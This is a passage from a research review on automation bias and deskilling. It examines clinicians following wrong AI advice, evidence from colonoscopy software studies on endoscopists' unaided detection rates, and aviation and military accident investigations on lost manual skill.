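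A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Doctors diagnosed better with either approach than with conventional resources, but they were not clearly better than AI alone. Asking doctors to answer first therefore does not guarantee that they will add to the AI's accuracy.

Answering first may also leave people more confident without making them more careful. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. When they changed their rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as to say that they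 trusted it more.

On balance, having people answer before they see the AI's output seems worthwhile where accepting a wrong output is especially dangerous. It may also help people keep their skills, but these experiments did not measure that benefit, which would take months to appear.

### How much experience protects

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice, but how much varies widely between studies. When the AI's suggestions on mammograms were wrong, the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study scored about 26 percentage points higher than the inexperienced ones. However, there were only five very experienced radiologists, and they still rated more than half of those images incorrectly.

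*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience gave stronger protection among nine readers of brain scans. On scans where the software had wrongly flagged an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 63.3% of readings without AI and only 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings per group in each condition, these percentages are imprecise, but the pattern fits the mammogram results.

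Xu and colleagues described the primary care physicians in their study as resilient, because AI helped them even when its diagnosis was wrong. Members of the public became less accurate when the AI was wrong, by 14.6 percentage points when they saw only its prediction and 21.1 when they also saw a language model's explanation. The two groups did different tasks, so comparing them doesn't directly measure the effect of expertise. The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, according to Columbia DBMI.

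The physicians' resilience may be less impressive than it appears. Without AI, they put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, so they had few right answers to lose. With AI, they did so in about 33% of cases, although the AI was right in about 79%. Some of them may have resisted wrong advice because they gave little weight to any advice, rather than because they could tell it was wrong.

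Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with a prediction alone and gained least from a language model's explanation. Zewe also reports that the people who deferred most to the AI were those who did worst without it. This supports the case for keeping unaided skill, but it is a correlation, and other differences between these people could explain it.

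Experience seems to help less when the software misses something. The breast-screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still caught far fewer of the cancers the software had not flagged. An expert can reject a false flag by examining the spot it marks, but to catch a cancer the software missed, the expert has to search the whole image as if the software were not there. The study did not compare experts with novices, so it can't show whether experience gave partial protection.

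Some of this weakness may not be specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

### Whether training helps

Doctors who have learned about AI's limitations can still follow its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the AI.

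The doctors who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other doctors. These averages cover all six cases, three of which contained errors. If the errors did harm only in those three, the loss there was about twice as large.

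The trial can't measure how much the course helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost twice as much accuracy, or no more than these did. The only firm conclusion about training is that 20 hours of it did not fully protect these doctors from wrong AI advice.

The same problem affects the trial of 58 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had also received training in language models. Access to a model raised their scores by 27.5 percentage points after adjustment, compared with two points for the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial. The training may not explain the larger gain, because the doctors in Pakistan who worked without a model scored only 42.6%, which left much more room for improvement. Even if training helped them get more from correct advice, the trial did not test whether it helped them reject wrong advice.

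So far, there is little evidence that attempts to adjust people's trust in AI help. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested an exercise meant to help physicians match their trust to a system's reliability. Physicians who did the exercise were no more accurate than those who did not, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. The exercise did not warn them when they trusted the system too much, so a version with feedback might work better.

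In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students with unchanged accuracy did, so the students did not seem able to tell when its influence was harmful. The article recommends coursework on AI and its limitations, but its before-and-after comparison can't show whether such coursework helps.

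The national-security experiment suggests that a little knowledge of AI could increase deference to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI or a human. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with somewhat more were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most. The researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so other differences between these groups could explain the pattern. Serving officers may also respond differently from these members of the public, because officers have practised the task and answer for the consequences.

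None of these experiments shows that training makes people better at catching an AI's errors. A direct test would randomly assign some doctors or officers to training, then give everyone the same mix of right and wrong advice. Researchers would need to count the right advice people rejected as well as the errors they caught, since suspicion alone raises both.

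## Doctors' unaided performance after AI entered routine use

To learn whether months of working with AI leave doctors less able to work alone, researchers need records from ordinary practice in which doctors who use AI sometimes work without it. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can show whether doctors follow bad advice, but it is too short to detect a gradual loss of skill. Most of the available evidence comes from colonoscopy, where many clinics already record what each doctor finds and can easily switch off the computer-aided detection (CADe) software.

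### The fall in four Polish centres

The usual example of deskilling in medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced CADe in late 2021 as part of a trial. The equipment automatically switched the software on for some days and off for others. The researchers later compared colonoscopies from the three months or so before the software arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average.

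| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | None | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). The doctors found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, at about the same rate in both periods, roughly 0.06 per colonoscopy. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second.

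### What a lower detection rate means for patients

Doctors remove the adenomas they find, which prevents some cancers. An abstract in the *Sixth Annual Mediclinic Middle East Research Conference* cites an estimate that each one-percentage-point rise in the adenoma detection rate (ADR) is associated with a 3% lower risk of colon cancer. By that estimate, a six-point fall would raise patients' risk by about 20%.

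That calculation assumes that every change in ADR has the same effect on cancer, which is doubtful. Henry and East suggest in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) that ADR predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel lining. Software that points out tiny adenomas already in view can raise the rate without making the inspection more thorough. No randomised trial has yet shown that CADe reduces cancer cases or deaths, according to the 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

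By the same reasoning, the fall in Poland matters most if the doctors had begun to inspect less thoroughly. The number of advanced adenomas found held steady, which is mildly reassuring, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of nearly half.

### Different patients and a different season

More of the patients seen after AI arrived were men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), which should have raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR), but patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60 barely changed the result. The researchers were less able to account for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown in 37% of cases and their adjusted estimate separated only alarm symptoms, such as bleeding, from everything else. When they sorted the examinations into five groups by reason, including "unknown", ADR had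 fallen in every group, though each fall could have been due to chance.

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that their result could have been affected by Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been able to wait may have had fewer adenomas than those seen earlier. The rise does not necessarily mean that the doctors were busier, because they were no longer doing the screening examinations.

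The results with the software switched on also suggest that the mix of patients had changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same product raised ADR by about 20% in relative terms. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, switching it on should have produced an ADR of about 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without the software a few months earlier. Deskilling could explain this if doctors were now examining less of the bowel lining, since the software can mark only what the camera shows. But a simpler explanation is that fewer of these patients had adenomas.

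The season also changed, from mostly autumn in the first period to mostly winter in the second. The researchers had no figures for the same months in another year, or for similar centres without AI. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) made a useful comparison of this kind in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*. They gave CADe to randomly selected US veterans' hospitals and compared them with 97 that did not receive it. ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where the software was available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where it was not. That fall is small, but it is an average over many hospitals, and the rate at a single clinic could change much more by chance.

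The fall also varied widely between the Polish centres. The table gives the unaided ADR at each centre. The later figures come from subtracting the earlier counts from the published totals.

| Centre | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) |

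The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the other centres had less room to fall, but also that the pattern could be regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually good few months will usually do less well in the next few, even if nothing else changes. The same doubt applies to the results for individual doctors. The rate for the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the shortfall, while the change among the 14 men (25.2% to 22.4%) could easily be due to chance.

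### How the centres assigned patients

The trial's random assignment does not protect against these problems, because it determined only whether the software was on or off on a given day after it had arrived. It therefore supports a comparison between 25.3% with the software on and 22.4% with it off. The evidence for deskilling is the comparison between 28.4% before the software arrived and 22.4% without it afterwards, and patients were not randomised between those two periods.

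Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that it is unclear whether all the later unaided patients had been randomly assigned to that group. He also regards differences between the earlier and later patients as a major concern. Each centre contributed almost exactly 200 colonoscopies to the earlier group, which would be a surprising coincidence if the researchers had counted every eligible examination over about three months. The article doesn't explain this.

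Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from their results that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of CADe. If working with the software makes doctors worse without it, they will do badly in a trial's unaided group, and the software will look better than it is. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had used AI. The veterans' hospitals offer a partial test. ADR rose at the hospitals with CADe compared with both their own earlier results and hospitals that had not received it, so at least some of the benefit seems real. Dominitz and colleagues did not test whether doctors at the equipped hospitals had become worse without the software, and say the question remains open.

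### Lost skill or less effort

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were experienced, and they still did nearly half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without the software. In the 2025 meta-analysis of skill decay, people who stopped practising took about six and a half months to lose half of their gains in accuracy. Doctors who were still practising are unlikely to have lost a fifth of their detection rate in about three months through forgetting alone.

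Reduced effort could affect performance much faster. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the software was on, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software to draw a box on the screen may keep searching the same way when it is off.

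The researchers had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the colonoscope. Such data would have helped to test this explanation, because a shorter withdrawal after AI arrived would have suggested that doctors were making less effort or were under pressure to get through the waiting list.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable interpretation in a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They think doctors may practise spotting polyps less because they are turning their attention to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel lining and judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure how much of the lining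 doctors exposed or how well they judged growths, so it offers no evidence that they had improved at either. Doctors who exposed more of the lining should also have found more adenomas, unless they had become considerably worse at recognising them.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried about sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer but which the Polish study's ADR did not include. Budzyń and colleagues agreed in their reply that deskilling might be worse for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They also called their study "hypothesis-generating" and said that better studies are needed to determine whether the effect is real.

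### Three years at a Japanese hospital

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result. From January 2021 to December 2023, one Japanese centre had CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The 53 endoscopists worked both with and without the software throughout, much as the Polish doctors did.

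The researchers tracked each group of doctors with a running score of successes and failures against a set standard. A change in the score's slope shows a change in performance. When working without the software, doctors whose ADR had been below 25% before it arrived showed no significant change. Those who had started at 25% or above "maintained" a higher rate, according to the study's abstract, while *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) says that they continued to improve. In both accounts, unaided detection did not decline.

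Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain this result, because the rates of doctors selected for a high past rate should tend to fall, and these doctors' rates did not. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, better equipment or attention from researchers, and any of these could have hidden a loss caused by AI. No comparison group worked without the software throughout, so nobody knows how much these doctors would have improved without it.

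*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls this the "first robust evidence" that long-term use of CADe does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong for a study of one centre, and the editorial notes that the researchers included developers of the software. It also states that the fall in the Polish study was largest among less experienced endoscopists, although all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

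### Why the unaided group had more cancers

Henry and East noticed that in the Japanese data, adenomas of 6 millimetres or more, adenomas with highly abnormal cells (high-grade dysplasia) and invasive cancers were all significantly more common in the group examined without CADe. Henry and East suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The software would be causing this harm while it is running, not through a loss of unaided skill, but it would mean that a steady ADR is poor evidence that patients are safe.

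Okumura's group gave the underlying numbers in *Reply to Henry and East*.

| Finding | With CADe | Without CADe | Chance of a gap this large if there were no real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | 72 (3.0%) | 79 (4.6%) | 0.9% |
| Invasive cancers | 16 (0.7%) | 31 (1.8%) | 0.1% |
| Advanced growths overall | 4.1% | 4.7% | 39% |

The percentages in the first two rows can't all be shares of patients, because each group had 2,356 patients and 79 is 3.4% of that, not 4.6%. They fit much better as shares of all the growths found. If so, CADe would lower them by finding more small growths, even if it didn't change the number of dangerous ones found. Counted per patient, high-grade adenomas were almost equally common in the two groups. Cancers were still about twice as common without CADe, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies, because a gap that large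 would arise by chance roughly 3% or 4% of the time.

The group's main defence is that these cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across. Doctors would probably see growths of that size with or without software, so the group attributes the gap to differences between patients that the matching missed. This is plausible, but it weakens the reassuring result. If sicker patients ended up in the rooms without CADe, unaided detection there would have looked better than it was. That imbalance could have hidden a decline over time only if it grew during the three years, which the published summaries do not rule out.

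### Reconciling Poland, Japan and Norway

The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change in unaided detection after the software was removed, but this result conflicts with the Polish study less than the trial's conclusion suggests. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used CADe and in 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12, so the true rate after removal could have been from about 23% to 31%. The Polish study's interval was 0.53 to 0.89, so an 11% to 24% fall in the odds of detection would fit both studies.

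The Norwegian doctors' individual results also show how much these rates fluctuate. Rates fell for three of the six experienced doctors and rose for the other three. One doctor's rate rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, but the final-phase figure is based on only 47 colonoscopies.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish researchers measured unaided work while doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians measured it after doctors no longer had the software. Any deskilling might therefore be temporary. This would fit with doctors making less effort while they had AI, since they could try harder once they knew it wasn't coming back. But the difference in timing doesn't explain the Japanese result, because those doctors also alternated between working with and without the software and showed no decline.

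The studies also measured different outcomes. The Norwegian study excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. The Polish doctors may have missed mostly small adenomas, since the number of advanced ones they found held steady. If so, the Norwegian measure would not have detected much of a similar decline. The comparison of endoscopists trained with and without CADe concerns how people acquire the skill, so it doesn't show what happens to doctors who already have it.

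Together, the three studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists is unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller or temporary one.

### Radiology, pathology and mammography

Workplace evidence outside colonoscopy is much harder to find. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 for studies of AI in diagnosis, including studies of how doctors perform without AI after using it. The Polish study was the only direct evidence the review found on that last question. The search was not exhaustive and missed the Japanese and Norwegian studies, so it may also have missed work in other specialties.

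The mammography experiments in which software led readers to miss cancers measured performance with the AI present, so they do not show how well doctors read unaided after using AI routinely. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, but the trial does not show how well those radiologists would read if they lost it.

Colonoscopy is easier to study because a doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) is available soon after the examinations. In breast screening, a missed cancer may come to light only years later, and cancers are so rare that each reader needs thousands of cases before a change becomes visible. But radiologists and pathologists, unlike endoscopists, can reread the same set of old images. A hospital could have its doctors read a fixed set of cases with known diagnoses before it introduces AI, then read a matched set without AI each year.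 This would remove differences between patients, although doctors who know they are being tested may try harder than usual.

### What would settle the matter

Researchers can use before-and-after records to establish that doctors found fewer adenomas in one period than in another, but to show that AI was the cause, they also need to know what would have happened without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with AI for one period and without it for another, in random order.

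In a crossover with only two groups, researchers would still have to compare doctors working alone in the second period, after using AI, with doctors working alone in the first, before using it. A change in season or patients between the periods could distort the comparison, as may have happened in Poland. A third group that works without AI throughout would solve this, because researchers could then compare unaided doctors with and without past exposure to AI in the same weeks.

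Such a trial would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and about 3,400 to detect a fall half that size. Both numbers would have to be higher to allow for differences between doctors. Dominitz and colleagues drew on more than 330,000 colonoscopies, so a large health system could run such a trial by switching the software off in randomly chosen weeks.

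Researchers could also have a second doctor repeat a sample of the examinations straight away. This would show what share of the adenomas the first doctor missed, a measure that depends much less on how many adenomas the patients have.

The AI-free periods would need to last several weeks, with withdrawal times recorded throughout, to distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. If doctors took longer over each inspection and detection recovered within days, they had probably been trying less hard. If inspection times stayed the same and detection recovered slowly or not at all, they had probably lost some skill.

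## What accident investigations show about lost manual skill

Accident investigators can often reconstruct, second by second, what a machine did and how its crew responded, which is more detail than researchers get from comparing months of colonoscopy records. But investigators mostly study failures, and they rarely know how skilled a crew used to be. The four cases in this section come from airlines and the military, and all involve conventional automation or controls, not AI.

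### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs what happened next.

Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilots needed to keep the aircraft roughly level, recognise that the airspeed readings were unreliable, and follow the procedure for that fault. The procedure was to set a known pitch and thrust and switch off the flight directors' steering guidance.

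The pilots noticed the fault almost at once. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot who was monitoring said, "we've lost the speeds". But the copilot who was flying had already raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. In a later simulation without the flying copilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually but its pitch and altitude changed little.

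A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose, although only lowering it could have helped. All three airspeed displays matched again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but the copilots never recognised the stall, and neither did the captain, who returned about half a minute later. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

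The cockpit displays made the stall harder to recognise. The flight director disappeared and returned several times, and was showing a command to climb when the stall warning began. The warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings it depended on. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, as if lowering the nose had been the mistake. The crew therefore ignored the stall warning, which was correct, and may have followed the flight director's mistaken command to climb.

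Both copilots had practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure in a simulator, one about four months earlier and the other about six, so lack of recent practice is not a sufficient explanation. But they had expected the fault in that exercise, and neither had trained in manual handling at high altitude. They had experienced stall warnings only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is larger. The BEA concluded that training did not reliably build or maintain the skills needed to recognise a stall.

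An internal Air France safety review had also found some evidence of weak manual skill across the airline: long-haul pilots and those the airline had trained from scratch sometimes flew poorly. The copilots had made only three landings between them in the previous 30 days. The long-haul captains who flew less accurately in Haslbeck and colleagues' simulator study also typically made few landings, but landing practice would not have taught anyone to handle a stall at 38,000 feet.

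Air France replaced its remaining probes of the type involved within days. That summer, it added a simulator session covering high-altitude flight without the normal protections, the approach to a stall, and landing without airspeed readings. The BEA asked European regulators to require regular practice in recovering from stalls, including at high altitude, and to put surprises into training. It also called for reviews of the stall warning and the flight director.

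In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash of AF447, reversing a 2023 acquittal. Both companies said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Airways' *Air France Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash* reports that the court listed probe icing and inadequate pilot training among the known risks that should have been addressed sooner.

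### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather with 307 people on board. The pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777 who had 9,684 total flight hours, according to Flight Safety Foundation. The instructor was supervising a trainee captain for the first time.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). After air traffic control told the crew to hold 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, the crew let the aircraft get too high. The trainee selected an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, so the autopilot began a climb. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle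 into "HOLD", a mode in which it no longer controlled speed.

None of the three pilots watching noticed the change. They could still have caught the problem by checking the airspeed. At 500 feet the speed was correct but falling, the engines were idling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. Under the airline's rules, the crew should have abandoned the landing. They realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet. The aircraft struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

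Asiana's policy emphasised full use of automation, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet, according to NTSB slides. One of the airline's simulator instructors told investigators that pilots avoided flying by hand because they feared blame for an imperfect landing, the Daily Herald reports. The NTSB concluded that with more manual flying in 777 training, the trainee would "most likely" have noticed the falling speed and added power, which is a reasonable judgment but can't be tested.

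The trainee also misunderstood how the autopilot and automatic throttle worked together, which the NTSB blamed on the systems' complexity and on poor explanations by Boeing and Asiana. The throttle would have returned to controlling speed and held 137 knots if both flight-director switches had been off at the same time, but the crew turned off one and then the other without ever having both off. Fatigue and weak supervision also contributed.

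In its 2014 letter to Asiana, *Safety Recommendation*, the NTSB asked for more manual flight in both training and passenger service. It also asked for simpler automation and a low-speed alert suited to landing. Asiana later added straight-in visual approaches to its syllabus, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The trainee had never flown one in a 777 without electronic guidance to the correct descent path, except in a simulator.

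### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one unit destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and had received no valid reply to its electronic request for identification. On 2 April, another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

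To prevent the first shootdown, the crew would have had to doubt the classification and find other evidence within moments, despite the unit's poor communications with its headquarters. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. A US Defense Science Board task force found in 2005 that operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving them more control over engagements and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

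John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, examined the human causes after the war. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he criticised the Army for automating tasks without working out what the remaining human role required. Crews had practised routine drills instead of learning to question the system and adapt to unfamiliar situations. Hawley argued that supervising automation takes more expertise than operating a simpler system, because the supervisor must understand both the battle and how the software's picture of it can be wrong. He concluded that a supposedly supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

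This argument extends Bainbridge's point that people who take over from automation need more skill than usual, but it concerns judgment rather than manual dexterity. Practice at firing missiles by hand would not have helped these crews much unless it also taught them to recognise a false track. The shootdowns also do not show deskilling, because the inquiries describe skills the Army had not adequately taught.

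### The USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The captain had seen the helmsman struggling to control both course and speed, and had ordered another sailor to take over speed. While making the transfer on touchscreens, the crew accidentally moved steering to the second sailor's station too.

The helmsman reported a loss of steering, although the equipment was working. The crew then tried to slow the ship, but the controls for its two propeller shafts were no longer linked, and at first only one shaft slowed. This helped swing the ship into the tanker's path. The sailors needed to see which station had control and take it back. They did so about three minutes after losing control, too late to avoid the tanker.

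In its 2019 report, the NTSB blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate operating procedures. It also found that the touchscreen design made errors more likely. Some of the sailors on watch were on temporary assignment from a cruiser with different steering controls. The same year, after crews said they preferred physical throttles, the Navy announced that it would put them back on destroyers with these touchscreens. A sailor can see or feel the position of a lever without reading a screen.

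This case is weak evidence that automation erodes skill. The sailors misunderstood a control system they had not learned properly, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they had once known how to use it. Practice at transferring control and recovering from a mistake would have been more useful than more practice at steering.

### Deskilling or never-skilling

None of these investigations included an earlier test of the same people, so none can show how much skill they had lost. Asiana 214 is the best evidence of deskilling, because the trainee captain had thousands of hours on other aircraft. NTSB slides describe the trainee as experienced but lacking critical flying skills. But the trainee was still learning to fly the 777 and may never have mastered the kind of approach that went wrong.

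The Air France copilots' difficulty looks more like never-skilling than lost skill, since nobody had taught them to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude. Hand-flying more landings alone would not fill that gap or fix the confusing displays.

### The accident totals

IATA's *Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026), a white paper from the airlines' trade association, counts 270 fatal accidents between 2005 and 2025. It attributes 63 of them, or 23%, to errors in manual handling or the use of flight controls. But it also gives 63 as the number of accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. Both figures could be right, since the first counts a type of error and the second counts a way the flight ended. The repeated 63 could also be a copying mistake, because the white paper's chapter on accident data gives no number for handling errors. Only IATA's online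 accident database could settle this, so the 23% is best treated as provisional.

Even if the number is right, the white paper's introduction goes too far in saying that these errors "caused" the accidents. The data chapter lists handling errors among several contributing factors, alongside failures to follow procedures and wrong automation settings, and one accident can involve all of them. A handling error also doesn't show that the pilot had lost a skill, because even a well-practised pilot can make one under pressure.

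The same data show how much safer flying has become. The table's figures for the earlier period are IATA's totals minus its figures for 2020 to 2025.

| | 2005 to 2019 | 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 235 | 35 |
| Average per year | 15.7 | 5.8 |
| Loss of control in flight | 101 | 7 |
| Controllable aircraft flown into the ground | 57 | 6 |

Air traffic collapsed during the pandemic, which explains part of the fall, but IATA reports that fatal accidents per million flights have also declined. The figures in the last two rows may rise as investigators classify recent crashes.

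Pilots now use automation for roughly 90% to 95% of a flight, by IATA's estimate. If this has eroded their manual skill, it has not caused enough accidents to reverse the overall improvement in safety. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reports that Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the NTSB, said when presenting the Asiana findings, "Automation has made aviation safer". But better warning systems, aircraft and training also contributed to the improvement, so accident totals cannot show how much manual skill pilots have kept or whether more practice would have saved more lives.

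### Two reviews of dependence on automation

A working group convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) combined accident reports with other evidence in 2013. SKYbrary's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2025), an online summary of the group's report, lists 18 recommendations based on 28 findings. The first was to develop standards for maintaining manual flying skills, give pilots opportunities to practise those skills, and test the skills directly. The second was to improve awareness of automation modes through training and, in the longer term, to make the modes fewer and simpler. The group treated skill and design as connected problems, which fits the Asiana accident. Its advice on practice helped shape later guidance on pilot training.

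In 2024, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, returned to the subject in Circular 361. According to IATA's summary, Circular 361 calls dependence on automation a continuing global safety problem. It defines dependence as accepting what the automation does without adequately checking it, which is close to automation bias. Possible causes include airline policies that require automation without encouraging manual flight, and the consequences include pilots' reluctance to fly by hand.

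Nobody can measure dependence on automation directly, so ICAO infers it from signs such as poor monitoring of speed and altitude. These signs can have other causes, so an analyst who counted every missed speed reading as dependence would exaggerate the problem. The NTSB, for example, attributed the Asiana crew's poor monitoring to expectation, workload and fatigue as well as reliance on automation.

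### The failures that crews caught

Knowing how a flight ended makes the right action look more obvious than it was in the cockpit. Looking at how other crews handled the same fault can reduce this bias. BEA examined 13 earlier losses of reliable airspeed readings on Airbus A330s and A340s. The aircraft stayed within safe flying limits in all 13, and crews generally kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents. However, BEA found no sign in the records that any crew had applied the full procedure, and many pilots who faced similar faults had doubted the stall warning.

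These flights suggest that basic control of the aircraft mattered more than remembering every step of the procedure. They also show that Air France 447's crew was not unusual in missing the procedure or distrusting the warning. But the faults on these flights were relatively brief, so their crews may have had an easier task.

Thirteen successful flights are far too few to estimate how often pilots rescue a failing system, and they include only the cases with enough information to study. BEA noted that crews' reports often failed to convey how serious an event had been. Airlines would need to combine such reports with routine flight data to find the failures that crews handled well. The FAA working group recommended using several sources of data in this way, and recording good human performance as well as bad.

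## What pilot training rules require

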